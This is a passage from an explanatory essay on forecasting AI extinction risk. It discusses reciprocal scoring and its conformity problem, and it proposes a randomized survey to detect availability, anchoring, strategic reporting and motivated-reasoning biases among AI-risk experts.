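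Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records and randomly divide them into two groups. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group, and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the others to study the evidence carefully, her best strategy is to study it carefully too.

In the preprint *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method with 1,284 people and ten questions that resolved within a month, on subjects such as the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy (ordinary scoring), another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group received no score. On the main measure, reciprocal scoring improved on the control group by about 95% as much as ordinary scoring did, and on a second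 measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, by about two-thirds as much.

The obvious objection is that the method rewards conformity. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is *t* but expects the others to say *m*. If she loses α(*f* − *t*)² for reporting a number *f* that differs from her belief, and π(*f* − *m*)² in prize money for missing the others' forecast, her best report is

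*f* = (α*t* + π*m*) / (α + π)

If an expert believes the risk is 1%, expects others to say 5%, and cares three times as much about winning a prize for matching them as about the truth, she will report 4%. Experts could then all move toward a famous number such as Ord's 10%, because it is an easy guess at what others will say.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from each other, so *t* and *m* should be about the same. Their experiment supports this for oil prices, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. They also argue that private information would rarely matter in large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a useful article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This argument doesn't apply to confidential results inside an AI company, which outsiders can't find however many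 of them look. An employee who knew of such results would score better by ignoring them and predicting what outsiders would say.

The XPT used a version of this method for AI risk, though there was no way to check whether it made those estimates more accurate. Participants also gave their own probabilities separately, a sensible precaution because it let them predict the crowd's answer without pretending to agree with it.

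### A survey that could measure all three biases

A single study could test for availability, anchoring, motivated reasoning and strategic reporting. It would recruit 360 AI-risk experts who agree that the organisers may publish their answers under their names. A week before the survey, everyone would read the same arguments for and against a high risk, and two stories of equal length, one about an AI takeover and one in which people handle AI well. None of this material would contain a probability.

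On the day, each expert would retell one of the stories from memory, see some real estimates by other experts, and learn whether the organisers would publish her answer with her name. She would then estimate the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage and as odds, in random order. Finally, she would see every estimate shown to any of the experts and revise her own.

The motivated-reasoning test needs another 80 people, all applicants for AI-safety grants whom the funder had rated about equally. The funder would pick 40 of them by lottery to receive grants. All 80 would give anonymous estimates of AI risk before the draw and again a year later.

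| Bias | What the organisers randomise | What they record | Result that would indicate the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Which story an expert retells | First estimate, and how hard the retelling felt | Higher estimates after the takeover story |
| Anchoring on other experts | Whether she first sees high estimates or low ones | First and revised estimates | A gap that remains after everyone has seen both sets |
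| Strategic reporting | Whether her answer is named or anonymous | First estimate | A gap between named and anonymous answers |
| Motivated reasoning | Which applicants receive a grant | Private estimates before and a year after, plus paid forecasts of safety-test results due soon | Winners' estimates rise more than losers', and their forecasts of the tests err towards danger |

The safety-test forecasts help to distinguish motivated reasoning from learning. Grant winners should learn something from a year of safety research, which could justify a higher estimate of AI risk. But what they learn should also make their forecasts of the tests more accurate, so if they predict more failures than occur, and the unsuccessful applicants don't, the grant has probably biased them.

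Every expert contributes to the first three comparisons, so each comparison would have 180 people in each group, about the number needed to detect a twofold difference. The grant comparison can be smaller because researchers would follow the same people over time. If their estimates typically change by a factor of three in a year, 40 winners and 40 losers would be enough to detect a twofold effect. Companies are unlikely to hand out shares by lottery, so researchers would still have to study share sales to measure the effect of equity.
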